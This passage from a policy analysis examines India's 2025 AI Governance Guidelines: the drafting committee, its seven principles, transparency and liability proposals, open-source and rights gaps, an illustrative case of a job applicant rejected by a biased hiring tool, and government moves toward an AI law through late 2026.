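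The submissions may still have had an effect, since a ministry may take a request seriously because several groups make it. In that case, the groups share credit for the result. Crediting one of them would require more specific evidence, such as an unusual proposal that reappears in similar words, a citation, or a record of the committee's discussions.

Mohanty's paper comes much closer to meeting that test. He listed six ways to hold companies to voluntary promises, and the same six appear in the Guidelines, whose endnotes cite his paper. Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists him as a member of the drafting committee. Its chair was Balaraman Ravindran, who had commented on a draft of Mohanty's paper. But Mohanty was partly reporting what his interviewees had told him, and the subcommittee had proposed transparency reports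 before he did.

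## How the final Guidelines compare

The final Guidelines run to just over 60 pages and bind nobody. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, hosts the official copy.

An annexure to the Guidelines lists eleven members of the drafting committee. Six came from MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the telecom department. Balaraman Ravindran, the chair, had also led the subcommittee. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank, had served on it too. The other two members were Amlan Mohanty and Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal. The annexure lists none of them as representing a digital rights group. The Guidelines' endnotes cite work by Matthan and iSPIRT, as well as Mohanty's paper on self-regulation.

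The committee took its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of India's central bank. They are Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. The draft report had a joint principle for privacy and security, but the final list has no privacy principle. The final list also omits "do no harm", although News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reported that the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, used that phrase to sum up the framework at the launch.

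The Innovation over Restraint principle is new, and it is narrower than its name suggests because it applies only when all other things are equal. It should not stop a regulator from acting on good evidence that a system injures people. But regulators often have to decide before there is much evidence, and in those cases the principle favours allowing the system.

The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". It wanted regulators to enforce those laws promptly and the government to fill gaps with amendments. One possible gap is in the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could learn the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that reads medical scans.

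Without the text of SFLC.in's recommendations, there is no way to tell which changes from the draft, if any, it had asked for.

### Transparency

The subcommittee had suggested transparency reports as one possible voluntary commitment. The committee asked everyone who develops or deploys AI in India to publish them, and to evaluate the risk of harm in the Indian context. The reports might include red-teaming results, impact assessments and the steps a company has taken to reduce risks.

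The Guidelines make a large exception for reports that contain "any sensitive or proprietary information", which companies should share confidentially with the relevant regulators. The committee did not ask for a public version with the sensitive parts removed, or say who decides what is proprietary. Almost any useful account of how a model fails will include something its maker would prefer to keep secret, so a cautious company could withhold the whole report from the public and still follow the Guidelines. The best argument for the exception is that a regulator might learn more from a frank private report than from a sanitised public one. However, the committee also expects competitors and civil society to monitor companies, and they cannot use confidential reports to do so.

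The committee wanted transparency mainly to help regulators, who it said do not fully understand how companies in the AI value chain deal with each other. Users would get explanations "to the extent technically feasible". Access Now had wanted developers to tell the public what kinds of data they trained on, but the committee did not ask them to.

The subcommittee had proposed only to study watermarks and labels for deepfakes. The committee wrote that "immediate action is required", but proposed that an expert committee develop global standards for authenticating content and that a new government body conduct a further review. The committee acknowledged that malicious users can get around watermarks and that tools for tracing content may threaten privacy.

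### Accountability

The draft report left open how to divide responsibility among the companies involved in a system. The committee proposed graded liability, meaning responsibility in proportion to an actor's function, the level of risk and the care it took, but did not weight these factors. If a developer carefully builds a risky model and a hospital uses it carelessly, both might bear some responsibility, but the Guidelines provide no way to work out their shares.

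The committee wanted the Information Technology Act to define the roles of developers, deployers and users more clearly. The Act's current definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes. Like the subcommittee, the committee doubted that the Act's immunity for intermediaries would cover many AI systems.

The final Guidelines no longer include the subcommittee's "liability chains". Their main example of the techno-legal approach is now "DEPA for AI Training", which adapts an Indian system for sharing financial data with people's permission. Electronic consent tokens record that permission, which makes the use of personal data in training easier to audit. The committee conceded that the privacy technology can make models perform worse, and that the system does little about harm a model causes after training. The system therefore cannot do what the subcommittee had hoped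 liability chains would do.

People harmed by AI would be able to complain to the organisation that deployed it. The committee wanted these grievance channels to be easy to find, available in several languages and reasonably quick, but did not specify what a successful complainant should receive. An endnote compares the channels to the social media complaints process, in which users can appeal to a government committee, but the Guidelines do not propose an equivalent appeal for AI.

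The AI incident database would accept reports from individuals, companies, public bodies and regulators "without the threat of penalties". The reasoning is plausible, since companies are likely to hide mistakes if admitting them brings a fine. But the committee did not say whether a regulator could use a report as evidence when enforcing another law, or whether researchers or the public could see the records. It also dropped the expectation that public bodies would supply the first reports.

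The committee was inconsistent about what should be compulsory. It described voluntary measures as optional and legally unenforceable, but its recommendations include steps to "mandate" grievance channels, "impose" obligations on each type of actor and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors. Its discussion of liability proposes only to "recommend principles" on much the same subjects. The compulsory wording was probably deliberate, because the government's summary of 15 February 2026 also refers to "mandating" grievance channels and human oversight.

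The two positions are consistent if companies are meant to act voluntarily first and regulators to make some measures binding later. The committee said this could happen "as the industry matures", but not what would show that the industry had matured or how badly voluntary measures would have to fail first. The Guidelines have no legal force, so even "mandate" is only advice to the government.

### Open source

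The term "open source" does not appear in the Guidelines or in the draft report's principles and recommendations. The committee did recommend that AI systems be "open", in a list with "transparent" and "fair", but it did not define "open".

The government was more interested in access. By the end of August 2025, it was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. Its AIKosh platform grew from 1,500 datasets and 217 models at that point to more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models by February 2026. Access to AIKosh is "permission-based", and contributors keep control over how others use their data. This may persuade more organisations to contribute, but a developer who gets permission to use a dataset cannot necessarily share it or publish a modified version, as an open licence would allow.

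The government was also supporting four startups building Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. It would cover up to 25 per cent of their computing costs, with 40 per cent of that support as grants and 60 per cent in return for equity. The Guidelines don't mention any requirement that the startups release their weights or describe their training data. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the government could have asked for some openness in return for funding without passing a law.

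Graded liability could help volunteers who publish a model but cannot control how others use it, because an actor's function is one of the factors in determining liability. The committee did not discuss such volunteers.

The committee leaned towards a copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works), with some protection for copyright owners. It left the details to a separate committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Such an exception would make it safer for open developers to disclose their training data but could undermine the dataset licence that SFLC.in later drafted.

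### Rights

Under the committee's principle on bias, which is wider than the subcommittee's, AI systems should not discriminate "against anyone, including those from marginalised communities". The committee recommended audits to detect bias and testing with datasets that represent India's population, though neither would be compulsory for now.

The Guidelines are less clear on privacy. The committee stated that the 2023 data protection statute governs the use of personal data without consent to train AI models, but elsewhere it listed the exemption for training on publicly available personal data as unresolved. That exemption matters a great deal for SFLC.in's complaint about Meta AI, which concerned public posts. The committee also suggested amending data protection law to "encourage innovation", but was open to new rights as well, such as a right to move one's data between services.

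The committee gave more attention to vulnerable groups. It warned that recommendation systems can harm children by putting engagement ahead of their well-being, and that sexual deepfakes harm women most. It said a risk assessment framework for India should consider these groups, but proposed no specific protections for them.

For the government's own use of AI, the committee mainly recommended training. Officials would learn to buy AI systems and use them responsibly, and police would learn to investigate crimes involving AI. The committee did not discuss police use of facial recognition. An annexure on other countries describes New Zealand's charter for public-sector algorithms, which includes commitments to fairness and transparency, but the committee did not recommend one for India. The Internet Freedom Foundation and Access Now had wanted stronger rules for the state.

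Civil society has no designated seat in the proposed bodies. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the AI Governance Group, whose suggested members are all ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would support it with specialists in research, engineering, law, public administration and national security. Someone from a rights group could qualify as a legal expert but would not be guaranteed a place. The subcommittee had proposed a more inclusive coordinating body, which could have had members representing end users and the people whom data describes.

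### Illustration: a rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman from a Scheduled Caste, one of the historically oppressed castes that Indian law protects, applies for an accounting job at a private company. The company ranks applications with another firm's tool, which was trained on past hiring decisions and gives low scores to people from some neighbourhoods where many Scheduled Caste families live. It ranks her near the bottom, and she gets a short rejection email.

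The applicant would first have to find out that software was involved. The Guidelines encourage the company to explain how its system works but do not require it to. If she finds out, she can use the company's grievance channel, if it has one, but the company would be judging its own decision. She could also report the case to the incident database once it exists, which might help the government notice a pattern but would not get her an interview.

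The annexure on existing laws names four statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools:

- The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016.
- The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019.
- The Code on Wages, 2019, which covers gender discrimination in pay and recruitment.
- The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989.

Only the last of these laws covers caste. It is a criminal statute aimed at abuses by people, and it would be an awkward way to challenge a statistical pattern that perhaps nobody at the company intended or knew about. If the tool had marked her down for her religion or age instead, none of the four laws would obviously apply. The committee calls its list illustrative, so other laws may help, but it is odd that its examples leave these gaps.

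Graded liability would focus on the company that used the tool and the firm that built it. If the firm had tested for caste bias and warned its customers about the results, and the company had ignored the warning, most of the responsibility should fall on the company. But if both had taken reasonable care and the tool still discriminated, each could argue that it owed her little, although her loss would be the same. Graded liability is still a proposal, so she could not rely on it in court.

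She also has no obvious regulator to approach. The committee relies on sectoral regulators to enforce the law, and those it lists cover banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health. Its list of government agencies does not include the labour ministry. If the tool's maker had submitted its bias tests in a confidential report, it is unclear who would have received it.

### What has happened since

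In December 2025 the government described its approach in firmer terms, stating that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sectoral regulators would remain responsible for enforcement (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The claim about enforcement is correct, but the first claim is an overstatement, because the Guidelines do not forbid any system. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. Any real restriction would have to come from other laws.

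The February 2026 summary still listed the AI Governance Group and the expert committee as recommendations. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that by late April the government had set up an "Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group". This is probably the proposed group with a broader economic role, since it is also supported by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. Officials expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to plan retraining for workers. The expert committee was to consist of representatives from industry and the Indian Institutes of Technology, with no mention of civil society.

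The drafting committee also wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance with the accountability measures in the next 9 to 12 months. That period ended on 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether MeitY published a schedule, which the word "may" made optional.

The government did make binding rules, but under existing law. The February summary mentions 2026 amendments to the Information Technology Rules that deal with deepfakes and speed up the removal of harmful AI-generated content. On 30 March MeitY released a second set of draft amendments, which SFLC.in asked it to withdraw entirely. According to CIO&Leader's *SFLC.in Urges MeitY to Withdraw Draft IT Rules Amendments*, SFLC.in argued that the draft would significantly expand executive control over online speech and weaken constitutional safeguards. Tech Observer reported that SFLC.in also objected that platforms might remove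 lawful posts to be safe, that ordinary social media users would come under regulatory oversight, and that the changes could conflict with data protection rights.

SFLC.in was objecting to rules on online speech, not to the Guidelines. But the government was asking AI companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily while it proposed more legal control over what people post.

Officials soon began to question the view that India needs no AI law. Those in Aryan's report already expected the new group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. On 3 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines, said, "We may need to make a new law." Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that Krishnan thought rules under existing laws had been adequate for the initial problems, but that new threats might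 require more.

On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to publish a safety-focused consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he still wanted a "techno-legal solution" and thought industry should take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law.

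MeitY has continued to develop the techno-legal approach. At the end of October it launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The consultation paper missed its deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December.
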